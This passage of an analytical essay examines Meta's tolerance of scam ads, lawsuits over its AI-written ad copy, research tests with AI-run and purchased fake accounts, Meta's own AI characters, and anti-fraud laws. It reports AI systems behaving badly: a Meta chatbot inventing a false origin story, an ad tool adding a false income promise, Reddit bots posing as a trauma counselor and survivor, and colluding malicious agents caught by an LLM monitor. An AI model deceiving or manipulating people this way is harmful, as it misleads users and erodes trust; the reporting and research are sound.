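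Users can lose money when Meta ignores reports of a hijacked account. A recruiter for the Royal Canadian Air Force lost control of her Facebook account to a hacker, who used it to tell her friends that she had grown rich from cryptocurrency. She estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports about the account. Before Meta took it down, a former army officer who trusted her had lost C$40,000, and at least four other military colleagues had lost money.

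Advertising fees cannot directly explain this failure, because Meta charges nothing for such messages. A more likely reason is that Meta wanted to save money on staff and computers. It had laid off everyone on the team that handled advertisers' complaints about misuse of their brands, and it told safety staff to limit their use of computing resources. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had since substantially increased the number of people working on scam ads.

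### The 95% rule

Meta's software estimates the probability that each advertiser is committing fraud. According to the papers, the company bans an advertiser only if this probability is at least 95%. A lower threshold would stop more fraudsters but also shut out more honest businesses.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Meta suspects 3,000 advertisers of fraud. The software accurately estimates the chance of fraud at 97% for 1,000 of them, 80% for another 1,000 and 50% for the rest.

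| Ban at or above | Fraudsters banned | Honest businesses banned | Fraudsters left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 970 | 30 | 1,300 |
| 75% | 1,770 | 230 | 500 |
| 50% | 2,270 | 730 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 95% to 75% would remove 800 more fraudsters but also 200 more honest businesses. A ban does more good than harm when

chance of fraud × harm from leaving a fraudster > chance of honesty × harm from a wrongful ban.

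At 95%, the two sides are equal only if a wrongful ban does 19 times as much harm as leaving a fraudster in place.

That ratio is hard to defend if the victims' losses count in full. A wrongful ban can badly hurt a small shop that finds most of its customers on Facebook, but the shop can appeal, while fraud victims often never recover their money. The ratio makes more sense for Meta, because it loses the fees of any honest advertiser it bans, while victims bear most of the losses from fraud. Reuters' account doesn't show that anyone at Meta chose 95% by this reasoning.

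Meta could also use milder measures than a ban, which would make mistakes less harmful. It could pause a suspect's ads until the advertiser proved who they were, much as Match.com held back suspected scammers' messages to subscribers while it checked the senders.

According to the papers, Meta was also lenient with advertisers it had repeatedly caught. It would block a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open. A large advertiser runs more ads and will attract more mistaken flags, so some difference is fair, but mistakes alone seem unlikely to explain 500 strikes. The sums could also be large, as four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month.

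Some deceptive ads did not break Meta's rules. When police in Singapore sent the company 146 examples of scams, its staff found that only 23% violated its policies. The rest, they wrote, violated "the spirit of the policy, but not the letter".

### Higher prices for suspects

In 2024, Meta began charging suspected fraudsters below the 95% threshold more to win its ad auctions. These higher prices, which Meta called "penalty bids", can reduce scam ads while protecting its income.

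Suppose a suspected scam advertiser buys a million views for $10,000, or $10 per thousand, and other advertisers would pay $9 per thousand for the same views. Meta raises the suspect's price to $15 per thousand. If the suspect then buys only 400,000 views, Meta earns $6,000 from those and $5,400 from selling the other 600,000 to other advertisers. Users see 60% fewer of the suspect's ads, yet Meta's income rises to $11,400. Its income would fall below the original $10,000 only if the suspect gave up more than five sixths of the views.

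The $16 billion probably overstates what Meta would lose by removing every prohibited ad, because Meta could sell the space to other advertisers. In the example, if the suspect left, Meta would still sell the space for $9,000, so a ban would cost it $1,000 rather than $10,000. The actual loss depends on how much more scammers pay than honest advertisers.

According to Reuters, Stone said the surcharge was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and a slight fall in total ad revenue. If so, the surcharge did deter scams, and Meta did not simply earn more from fraud. But Stone gave no figure for either change. Like X's subscription fee, a surcharge should drive out the least profitable scams first. It also penalises honest businesses that the software wrongly suspects. Because Meta's system chooses ads according to people's interests,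 users who click on scam ads are likely to see more of them, so the remaining scam ads may go to the people most easily deceived.

In at least one case, Meta raised an advertiser's prices when it had good reason to ban the company. Meta had found that more than half of the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules on deceptive practices. Meta said it later cut ties with the company. When Reuters visited the area of the company's listed headquarters, in a mountain town nearly two hours from Beijing, it found that the address did not exist.

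### How much revenue Meta was willing to lose

According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted questionable advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million, in the first half of that year. The limit also counted revenue lost when honest ads were blocked by mistake. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. Stone said the number came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

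In six months, Meta earned $3.5 billion from scam ads that its staff thought carried "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure. The $135 million limit was less than 4% of that. Yet Meta planned to cut the share of its revenue that came from scams and other banned ads from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, a reduction nearly 19 times as large as the limit. It could have made this cut and stayed within the limit if honest advertisers bought most of the space the banned ads had filled, if other teams were responsible for much of the reduction, or if the limit was as flexible as Stone said. The limit was therefore probably less strict than it appears, though the manager evidently took it seriously.

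Meta expected to pay up to $1 billion in penalties over scam ads, which is less than it earned from the higher-risk ones in eight weeks. In a November 2024 document, staff wrote that the $3.5 billion from these ads almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. According to the same document, Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent, rather than voluntarily vet advertisers more thoroughly. Stone denied that this was company policy.

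Meta's staff compared fines with the total income from higher-risk ads, which may have made tolerating scams look more profitable than it was, because honest advertisers might have bought the same space. If they would have paid 90% as much, the $7 billion a year from higher-risk ads would be only about $700 million more than Meta could have earned without them, and a $1 billion penalty might be enough to change the decision.

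Meta made a similar calculation about checking every advertiser's identity. It estimated that the checks would cost about $2 billion to introduce and could reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or roughly $7.9 billion a year. Some of that lost revenue would have come from scammers. Meta decided to accept universal checks only where the law required them, as in Taiwan.

When Japan considered such a requirement, officials were judging Meta by searching its public Ad Library for scams. Meta's staff therefore repeatedly ran the searches they thought officials and journalists would use, and deleted the fraudulent ads that appeared. They said they wanted to make such ads "not findable" by regulators, investigators and journalists. Stone replied that this was not misleading, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library.

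The deletions helped users, but they made the searches useless as a test. If a country has 10,000 active scam ads and the popular searches find 500 of them, then after Meta deletes those 500, an official who runs the same searches finds none, while 95% of the scam ads are still running. Meta later used the method in other markets, including the United States, Europe and India.

### The pause in China

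China bans Facebook and Instagram but lets its businesses advertise on them abroad. In 2024, those businesses paid Meta $18.4 billion, about 11% of its revenue. Meta's staff calculated that about 19% of this income came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content, and that about a quarter of all such ads on Meta's platforms came from China.

Meta sells most of these ads through 11 large agencies and pays them a commission of roughly 10%. It gives their accounts special protection, so when its software flags one of their ads, the ad usually stays up until a person reviews it, which can take days. The agencies share accounts with smaller resellers, so Meta often doesn't know who the real customer is.

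A special team cut the banned share from 19% to 9% in the second half of 2024. According to a document from late that year, Meta then asked the team to pause "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on new Chinese agencies. By mid-2025 the banned share was back to about 16%. At 2024 sales, each percentage point was worth $184 million a year, so the crackdown removed about $1.8 billion a year of prohibited business, and about $1.3 billion of it returned.

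As in Ashley Madison's Canadian chart, the change went both ways, which suggests that Meta already had effective tools and chose to use them less. But Meta ended the freeze on new agencies at about the same time, so the increase doesn't show how much the team alone had achieved. The new agencies did contribute, since half of the $240 million a year in advertising from those newly verified broke Meta's rules. In late 2024, Meta again stopped verifying new agencies.

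Stone said that the team was always temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure but had told staff to "redouble efforts" against scams everywhere, including in China. He said that over 18 months Meta's systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners, usually before anybody saw them. Stone also said that Meta had stopped trying to bring Chinese ads into line with the rest of the world so that its specialists could work on more serious problems elsewhere, which would be a reasonable decision.

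Later messages make that explanation less persuasive. In May 2025, staff found 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had generated $28 million from prohibited ads in a month, most of it through protected accounts. When somebody asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". Staff proposed closing only a group of accounts that brought in $2.8 million a month, and wanted to check first that the people in charge of ad growth would not object. Stone said those figures were not final and that Meta removed many dozens of accounts.

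### Meta's reply

Meta called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". Stone said the estimate included many legitimate ads and that the company later found the true share to be lower, but he declined to give the corrected figure. He said Meta had made the estimate to justify planned spending on fighting fraud, and that the spending went ahead. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. He said the papers gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". Meta told Platformer that the papers focused on its efforts to measure the problem and left out much of its work to address it.

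Meta's estimate may well have been too high, since a broad search for prohibited ads will catch some legitimate ones. Still, managers trusted it enough to use it in setting targets for reducing the share of revenue from such ads, to 5.8% by 2027. Meta would have answered the criticism much better by publishing the corrected share than by calling the original estimate rough.

The 58% fall in reports is harder to judge. A drop that large would be surprising if scams had not become less common, but reports also fall when people stop reporting scams or fail to notice better fakes. Outsiders could tell these explanations apart by checking a random sample of ads.

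Removal totals are even less useful because, like Meta's counts of deleted fake accounts, they do not show how many got through. Platformer compares Meta's 134 million with the 415 million scam ads that Google removed in 2024 and suggests that Meta is doing worse. Meta's own staff made a better comparison in April 2025. After studying online communities where fraudsters discuss their work, they concluded that it was "easier to advertise scams on Meta platforms than Google".

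### Did Meta help write the ads?

Section 230 protects Meta from liability for ads that other people wrote. Meta's AI tools now write parts of some ads, which weakens that protection.

Horwitz tried the tools in November 2025. He told agencies that he wanted to run banned ads, then placed ads through them asking whether people wanted to earn 10% a week, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Meta's Advantage+ feature offered ten new versions, one of which promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system", although he had not claimed to have a system. He declined the suggestions, and his own ads still reached more than 20,000 people.

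Judge Richard Seeborg cited this test in *Bouck v. Meta*, a class action by people who lost money on a Chinese penny stock. They had clicked on ads that led to WhatsApp groups, where scammers talked up the stock to raise its price before it collapsed. At least 86 versions of the ads featured Savita Subramanian, a well-known Bank of America strategist. On March 24, 2026, Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230, in a decision that The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) quotes at length. The law does not protect a company responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the content, and the investors alleged that Meta's tools had generated some of the false statements.

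Meta argued that its tools were neutral and that the deception came from the scammers. That fairly describes a tool that changes a background or resizes a picture, which works the same way on honest and dishonest ads, but not one that adds a false promise. Seeborg accepted that the tools would not have produced the words without the scammers' request, but wrote that the language "is still the creation of Meta". The investors would still have had to prove that the tools wrote the false parts of the ads they saw, which Meta's records might have shown.

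Seeborg also thought a jury could find that Meta knew about the fraud, because the ads were "facially ridiculous" and had passed its review. Meta answered that software did much of the reviewing. The judge replied that Meta had chosen to use software and could not plead ignorance because of it. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, criticises this reasoning as superficial, because courts have not settled when a program's processing of an ad counts as the company's knowledge. Penalty bids could provide stronger evidence than a routine review. If Meta's software rated an advertiser as a likely fraudster and Meta therefore raised the price, it would be difficult for Meta to argue that it suspected nothing. However, a company that feared this use of its fraud scores might stop calculating them, the same problem that arose with Match.com's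 screening.

On June 11, however, Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* under a 1998 law that blocks state-law class actions over false statements connected with the purchase of certain securities. The investors had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to make the false statements, but that argument brought their case under the 1998 law. Another judge dismissed two similar suits in July for the same reason. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* puts the losses in those two cases at nearly $30 million.

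Section 230 gave Meta a stronger defense in *Suddeth*, the case that financial advisers brought after scammers used their names and faces in ads. They accused Meta of spreading the ads but not of helping to write them. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026), issued on the same day as the first *Bouck* ruling, Seeborg held that targeting and promoting somebody else's ad was a neutral service. He relied partly on *Dyroff*, which the 2022 ruling for Match.com had also relied on.

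The advisers tried again, Stanciuc reports, but dropped their claims about the ads and said that the impersonation took place only in WhatsApp chats. Meta called this concession "fatal". At a hearing in August, the judge called Meta's arguments "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*.

Three users filed a class action in September over crypto ads. Their case is closer to *Bouck* because they allege that Meta helped create the ads. MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Crypto Scams* (2026) reports that the ads led the users to WhatsApp groups, where scammers persuaded them to send money or cryptocurrency to digital wallets and then refused to let them withdraw it. The users may avoid the securities law that ended *Bouck* if they bought no securities it covers, but they will still need evidence that Meta's tools contributed to the deception itself.

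Suing Meta for breaking its own terms of service has not worked well either. Judge Seeborg rejected that claim in both *Bouck* and *Suddeth* because the terms set rules for advertisers but promise no specific action by Meta. In an older case, now before the Ninth Circuit, Meta argues that it never promised to perform "the impossible task" of keeping users from ever seeing misleading content, according to MediaPost's *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit* (2026).

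### Lawsuits by governments

Governments have also begun to sue. In December 2025, the U.S. Virgin Islands brought the first case by an attorney general over scams on Meta's platforms. Santa Clara County in California followed in May 2026, alleging that Meta's AI tools help create scam ads, according to *People of the State of California v. Meta*, a page by BLB&G, one of the county's outside law firms.

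On October 22, Rhode Island became the first state to sue Meta over scam ads. In *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office accuses the company of helping to create, refine and target such ads while assuring the public that it was fighting them. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes one ad that promised to reverse Alzheimer's disease in 45 days and ran in more than 2,000 versions. The state wants penalties for each violation, refunds for consumers, Meta's profits from the ads and a court-appointed monitor.

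*Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that Stone called the suit "unfounded". He said the attorney general had refused to discuss how Meta protects Rhode Islanders, and that in the past year the company had removed more than 159 million scam ads and expanded its checks on advertisers.

Rhode Island has an advantage over the investors in *Bouck*, because the 1998 securities law restricts private class actions but does not stop a state from enforcing its own consumer law. Section 230 is still a risk to the state's case. The advisers in *Suddeth* also accused Meta of misleading people about safety, and Seeborg held that Section 230 barred that claim as they had presented it. His decision does not bind a Rhode Island court, and the state also alleges that Meta helped make the ads.

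State penalties for scam ads could be much larger than the cost of up to $1 billion that Meta's staff estimated. Horwitz and Paul report that, the day before Rhode Island sued, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading consumers about the privacy of their data. A penalty that large for scam ads would exceed three years of Meta's estimated income from the higher-risk ones.

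## AI-run accounts on social media: outside tests and Meta's own characters

Much of what the public knows about Meta's scam ads, Twitter's bots and Ashley Madison's engagers comes from leaks and lawsuits. Researchers can also test a platform directly by running fake accounts on it, or paying for the services of fake accounts that other people run, and recording how many remain online. In some of the newer tests, a language model controls the accounts.

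### Tests with AI-run accounts

*Social Media Bot Policies* (Radivojevic, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to run AI accounts on X, Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, LinkedIn, Reddit and Mastodon in June and July 2024. The researchers, mostly from the University of Notre Dame, opened the accounts by hand, then used a program to log in and post text or pictures made by OpenAI's models. Facebook and Instagram each suspended three accounts as fakes before a fourth survived. X, TikTok, LinkedIn, Reddit and Mastodon took no action against theirs.

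The test can't support the researchers' conclusion that all eight platforms had failed to detect the bots. The posts contained little more than the word "test", and for ethical reasons the accounts did not interact with anybody. On Reddit, they posted in a private forum the team had created, and broke no rule. A company looking for spam or fraud would have found neither. One undetected bot is also weak evidence of a platform's detection rate. If a platform catches three out of four fake accounts, somebody who tries four times still has a 68% chance of getting at least one through.

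The test gives better evidence about labels. Mastodon's rules require bots to identify themselves, and TikTok requires a label on realistic AI-generated scenes. The researchers left out both labels, and neither platform noticed.

Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts in real conversations without telling the other participants. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the bots joined r/changemyview, a Reddit forum for debating opinions, and posed as a trauma counselor and a sexual assault survivor, among others. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that they posted 1,783 comments in about four months.

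404 Media reports that Reddit's spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, which generally means hiding an account's posts without telling its owner. The filters did much better than the Notre Dame test would suggest, perhaps because accounts that talk to people give a filter more evidence. But the filters may have flagged the accounts for how they behaved, not because a model wrote the comments. Reddit later banned all the accounts and said it had not known about the experiment, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*.

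A much larger group of AI accounts ran on X for 24 days in November 2024. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*) gave 1,120 accounts invented personalities and let a language model decide which posts to like and whom to follow. The researchers were studying X's recommendations, not testing whether X could detect the accounts. The accounts published nothing and were not very active, with about 200,000 post views in total, or seven or eight per account per day.

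Quiet accounts like these still matter to advertisers. Most of Twitter's daily users in 2022 didn't publicly post or like anything either, and Twitter counted them in the audience it reported. If X shows ads to an AI account that only reads posts, it can charge advertisers for those views.

### Buying fake engagement

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research body in Riga, has been buying fake likes, comments and followers since 2019 to see what platforms do about them. In the first test, more than 95% of the fake accounts it reported were still active three weeks later, according to the centre's *How social media companies are failing to combat inauthentic behaviour online*.

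For the latest edition, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) published 126 posts from 28 fake accounts of their own in autumn 2025 and hired ten sellers to promote them. Just over 30,000 fake accounts delivered more than 100,000 likes, comments, shares and other reactions. The researchers counted the reactions that remained after four weeks and the accounts that remained after five.

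| Platform | Price of a fake account (euro cents) | Accounts removed | Bought engagement still online |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% |

(Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give both figures for TikTok's remaining engagement.)

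The platforms removed an average of 50% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024. Without VKontakte, a Russian network, the average would still be 43%. This improvement helps less than it appears to. VKontakte deleted nearly all the accounts but left most of their engagement in place, and Bluesky deleted more than half and left all of it, so a customer who had bought likes to look popular would have lost little.

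These rates may also overstate how well platforms police accounts run by generative AI, because the sellers mostly used ordinary spam bots. The detection company Cyabra, which contributed to the study, found that newer fakes use AI to write comments that fit into real conversations. It classed 22% of 3,622 profiles discussing a Russian drone incursion into Poland as fake. Outsiders cannot easily check that figure, since it depends on Cyabra's own software.

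Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues also built a system that wrote posts, made pictures and videos, and published them on every platform in the test without further human help. Two months into the experiment, Bluesky had removed all four of the team's accounts there, and X had removed two of the four on its platform. Both companies cited inauthentic behavior.

In a separate test, the team bought fake accounts and used them to run ads on Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok and YouTube. The ads received 206,234 views for €130. The platforms spread these posts themselves as part of their advertising business, whereas ordinary fake accounts need other fakes to spread their posts.

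### Why prices are useful

The price of a fake account can show how hard a platform is to cheat, because sellers have to recover the cost of their failures. As a rough rule,

lowest price of a working account = cost of one attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed.

If each attempt costs a seller 5 cents and half succeed, the seller must charge at least 10 cents. If the platform blocks nine out of ten attempts, the minimum rises to 50 cents.

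Removal counts are harder to interpret because they depend so much on how many fakes people try to create, as with Facebook's billion deleted fakes. The reports that platforms file in the EU when they restrict content have the same problem. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) counts about 2.74 million reports from X in the synthetic media category and 717,000 from Threads, but notes that such counts do not measure how common synthetic media is. X might have more of it, look harder for it or file its reports differently. Companies also choose how to count their removals, whereas a seller of fake accounts has no reason to make a platform's defenses look good.

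A team at the University of Cambridge has turned this idea into a daily index. Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone, and the index tracks what sellers charge to get a fake account past that check. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), the team's paper in *Science*, describes prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. According to the university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the average price in the year to July 2025 was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia.

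The average worldwide price was 8 cents for Meta (presumably Facebook, since Instagram is listed separately), 10 cents for X and Instagram, and 11 cents for TikTok and LinkedIn. For WhatsApp, which Meta also owns, it was $1.02.

Some of these differences have causes other than policing. Verifications are expensive in Japan and Australia because of SIM card costs and photo ID rules, which no platform controls. WhatsApp accounts show a phone number, so anyone trying to influence an election needs local ones, and WhatsApp prices rose by an average of 15% in the month before national elections. The Cambridge team found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. Comparing platforms in the same country and week removes most of the effect of SIM costs. The index also tracks how many verifications sellers have in stock, but this is a weak guide to demand because stock can shrink either when buyers purchase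 more or when a platform makes new accounts harder to open.

Listed prices can be misleading too. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. At a listed price of 10 cents, a working account would cost about 48 cents from the unreliable seller and 11 cents from the reliable one.

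The price of an account also doesn't measure how long it survives after the sale. X accounts are among the cheapest in the NATO study, but X removed most of those that delivered engagement. Dividing the price of an account by the share that lasted five weeks gives a fairer comparison. On that measure, a lasting fake account costs about 1 cent on Instagram, 7 cents on X, 7.5 cents on TikTok, 14 cents on Facebook and €18 on VKontakte. X and TikTok are close because TikTok accounts cost more but nearly always survive. These are only estimates, because the accounts priced in the study were not necessarily the same kind as those that delivered the likes.

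A fake account that lasts costs less than 30 cents on every platform in the study except VKontakte. That price would deter a romance scammer even less than X's monthly fee does.

### Unable or unwilling?

Low prices don't prove that a company wants fake accounts, because the accounts may simply be hard to detect, and detection gets harder as the software writes more like a person. Checking accounts is also only part of preventing fraud. In the Integrity Institute's *Fraudulent advertising and account integrity*, a report for the British regulator Ofcom, people who have worked on online safety say fraud can enter at any stage, from opening an account to what happens after a user leaves the platform.

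*When AI Agents Collude Online* (2025) tested detection in a simulated social network. A language model that monitored public posts and comments flagged about three quarters of the malicious AI accounts and no harmless ones. One measure of the scams' success fell from 15% to 3%. But the harmless users were also language models, so the result is weak evidence of how often such a monitor would wrongly flag real people, whose behavior is much less predictable.

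As with the Twitter detectors, even a small error rate would matter. If 5% of accounts were AI-run and a monitor caught three quarters of them but also flagged 1% of real people, about one ban in five would be of a real person. People who use AI to improve their English would probably be among the first to be wrongly banned.

Asking the public to spot bots would not solve this. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) tracked accounts that people had looked up on Botometer, the bot-scoring program that Musk's experts used. By August 2026, X had suspended at most about one in eight of the 5,000 sampled accounts. X may have been slow to act, but many of the suspected bots may also have been real people whose opinions annoyed other users.

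Stricter checks have drawbacks for honest users too. Radivojevic and colleagues note that identity checks reduce anonymity and that fees shut out poorer people.

Some of the NATO results are harder to explain by difficulty alone. When the researchers showed TikTok a sample of their posts, it removed the fake engagement from those and left it on the others. TikTok could evidently remove such engagement once it knew where to look, though finding it is a separate problem. TikTok was the only company that agreed to discuss the results.

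Meta's two largest social networks also performed very differently. Facebook immediately suspended accounts created by the researchers' software, while Instagram let them through. In the advertising test, less than 1% of the fake comments the team ordered appeared on Facebook within three days, but on Instagram the team received more than three times as many as it had paid for. Meta publishes removal totals for Facebook but not for Instagram. The company clearly knows how to stop fake activity better than Instagram does, though the two apps may have different systems that are hard to merge.

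User reports led to few removals. No platform removed more than a quarter of the fakes the NATO team reported, and X removed only 2.5%. That figure understates X's overall removals, because X had already deleted most of the accounts by the time the team made its reports, five weeks after the purchase. Those that remained were probably the hardest to recognise.

The best evidence would be a company's own fraud scores for accounts that outsiders know to be fake. A regulator could authorise an auditor to place 500 AI-run accounts on a platform and then inspect the company's records. The company could hardly claim that such accounts are too difficult to detect if its software had rated 400 of them as probable fakes and it had left 300 of those in place. That claim would be much more credible if the software had rated only 50 as suspicious. The leaked papers about Meta's scam advertisers were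 so damaging because they described suspects that the company had already identified.

A company can also be unable to catch fake accounts because it chooses to spend too little on detection. To test for this, it could double the computing power and number of reviewers in a few randomly chosen countries, then count the extra fakes it caught and the bans it had to reverse on appeal. If the extra effort caught many more fakes and wrongly banned few real people, the company would have been saving money by leaving up fakes it could have caught. It could also lower its threshold for bans in some of those countries to see whether concern about wrongful bans justified the old threshold.

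### Meta's own AI characters

Meta also puts its own AI accounts on its services. In late 2024, Connor Hayes, a Meta vice president for generative AI, told the Financial Times that AI characters would "exist on our platforms, kind of in the same way that accounts do", with biographies, profile pictures and posts of their own, according to 404 Media's *Meta's AI Profiles Are Indistinguishable From Terrible Spam That Took Over Facebook*. GZERO Media's *Meta wants AI users but maybe not like this* reports that the aim was to make Meta's apps "more entertaining and engaging".

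Users who searched for such characters found some that already existed, including "Liv", whose profile described a "Proud Black queer momma of 2". Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025) reports that Liv was one of 28 AI personas from 2023 that Meta had removed by January 3, 2025. Meta said the personas were an early experiment and that it was deleting them to fix a bug that prevented people from blocking them.

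According to a 404 Media passage quoted by Willison (2025), Meta's AI-run profiles had stopped posting ten months before people objected to them, because hardly anyone was interested. Hayes's comments concerned future characters, and Meta did not withdraw them.

Unlike Ashley Madison's engager profiles, Liv's profile was labelled "AI managed by Meta", and its pictures had watermarks. Such a label does not prevent an AI character from making false claims. *Meta scrambles to delete its own AI accounts after backlash intensifies* (Morrow, 2025) describes a chat with another character, "Grandpa Brian", which claimed that its personality came from interviews with 100 retirees through a New York nonprofit. The nonprofit did not exist. Under further questioning, the chatbot wrote that Meta had built it to profit from emotional manipulation. This is not evidence of Meta's motives, since a language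 model can invent that kind of claim too.

Meta had meanwhile let users make their own characters with a tool called AI Studio. When it launched the tool, Meta (2024) said that replies from AI versions of Instagram creators would be clearly labelled. *Meta halts teen access to AI characters* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the company announced a temporary worldwide pause on teenagers' access to AI characters while it built versions for them, though adults could keep using the existing ones. That August, Meta stopped people from creating or editing characters, but left existing ones active and began moving them to newer models.

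In March 2026, Meta also announced that it was buying Moltbook, a Reddit-like site intended only for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for people. The agents post and reply to each other. Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reports that Meta hired both founders and did not disclose the price. Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents.

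A fake account on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents that Meta acquired, might have a human behind it. Techzine's *Meta acquires Moltbook social network for AI agents* reports that security flaws meant people could potentially pose as agents. Meta said the purchase would open up "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses", which suggests it wanted the agents more as tools than as an audience. It did not explain how it would earn money from them.

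### What a label changes

An honest, visible label prevents the kind of sale that Ashley Madison and JDI Dating depended on. Requiring one on every permitted AI account also makes enforcement simpler, because staff can remove an unlabelled AI account without proving that its owner intended fraud. But staff still have to find those accounts, since scammers will not label their own. Mastodon and TikTok overlooked missing labels in 2024, which shows that such a rule achieves little without detection.

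A labelled character can still earn Meta money, because people may enjoy talking to it even if they know it is software. If AI characters led 100 million people to see five more ads a day each, Meta would earn about $180 million a year without deceiving anyone. This assumes that Meta earns a tenth of a cent per ad, roughly what it earned from showing a scam ad. The people chatting would also count as active users, even if Meta excluded every AI account from its user count.

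In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that from December 16 it would use people's interactions with its AI features to choose their ads and other content. Someone who chats about hiking might see ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics to show ads, but users cannot opt out of the rest, according to *Meta will use users' AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (Nusca, 2025). *Meta adds new AI subscription packages* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta has since added paid AI subscriptions.

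A labelled character still differs from a fake account, because users can decide whether to spend time with software and advertisers still reach people. That choice means less if users cannot get rid of the character. In May 2026, Meta began testing an openly artificial account, @meta.ai, on Threads, and users found that they could not block it. More than a million posts discussed the problem, according to Engadget's *Threads users are pissed they can't block Meta's new AI chatbot*. Meta had called the same limitation a bug when it deleted Liv. The Next Web's *Meta AI arrives in Threads DMs for all users worldwide* (2026) reports that in late July, people in the five test countries could mute the account's replies or mark its posts as uninteresting, but the posts kept appearing in their feeds.

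## Laws that make platforms pay for fake accounts and fraud

Tinder's selfie check, Meta's threshold for banning suspected scammers and the labels on Meta's AI characters were decisions that the companies could reverse if they cost too much. A law can change a platform's financial incentives by making it pay for fraud it fails to stop. Four of the more developed rules differ mainly in when a platform has to pay and who gets the money.

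| Law | When the platform pays | Who receives the money | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's advertiser rule | It runs a scam ad from an advertiser it has not verified | The government | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act | A very large platform fails to assess or reduce serious risks | The EU | In force |
| EU Payment Services Regulation | It knows about illegal content and leaves it up, and a bank has to refund a victim | The bank | Awaiting a final vote |
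| Brazil's Supreme Court ruling | It carries an unlawful ad and cannot prove that it acted diligently | The person harmed | In force |

These rules mainly address fake accounts that third parties create. Fake accounts that a platform creates itself, such as Ashley Madison's "engager" profiles, need no special law because ordinary consumer law already covers a company's own deception.

### Taiwan's advertiser rule

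Taiwan provides the best evidence of what such a law can achieve. After a sharp rise in ads for investment scams, it passed a law in 2023 requiring social media platforms to verify anyone who advertised financial products. According to a Reuters investigation based on Meta's internal documents and republished by Carrier Management (2025), regulators told Meta to check these advertisers and to respond to reports of fraud within 24 hours. Meta asked for and received more time but still did not satisfy them. In 2024 the regulators extended the requirement to all advertisers and threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every scam ad it ran from an unverified advertiser.

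At a tenth of a cent per view, a scam ad would need about 180 million views, or nearly eight for every person in Taiwan, to earn Meta enough to cover a fine of about $180,000. With a fine that large, the government doesn't have to catch many ads. If an ad earns Meta $1,000, the company should expect to lose money by running it once the chance of a fine exceeds one in 180. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's profit in Taiwan, and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta hurried to verify its Taiwanese advertisers before the deadline.

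Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that stricter regulation had reduced the rate of investment scam ads by 96% over the past year and the rate of ads impersonating people by 94%. Meta's own tests found a much smaller effect, with verification immediately reducing scam ads by up to 29% in the places that required it.

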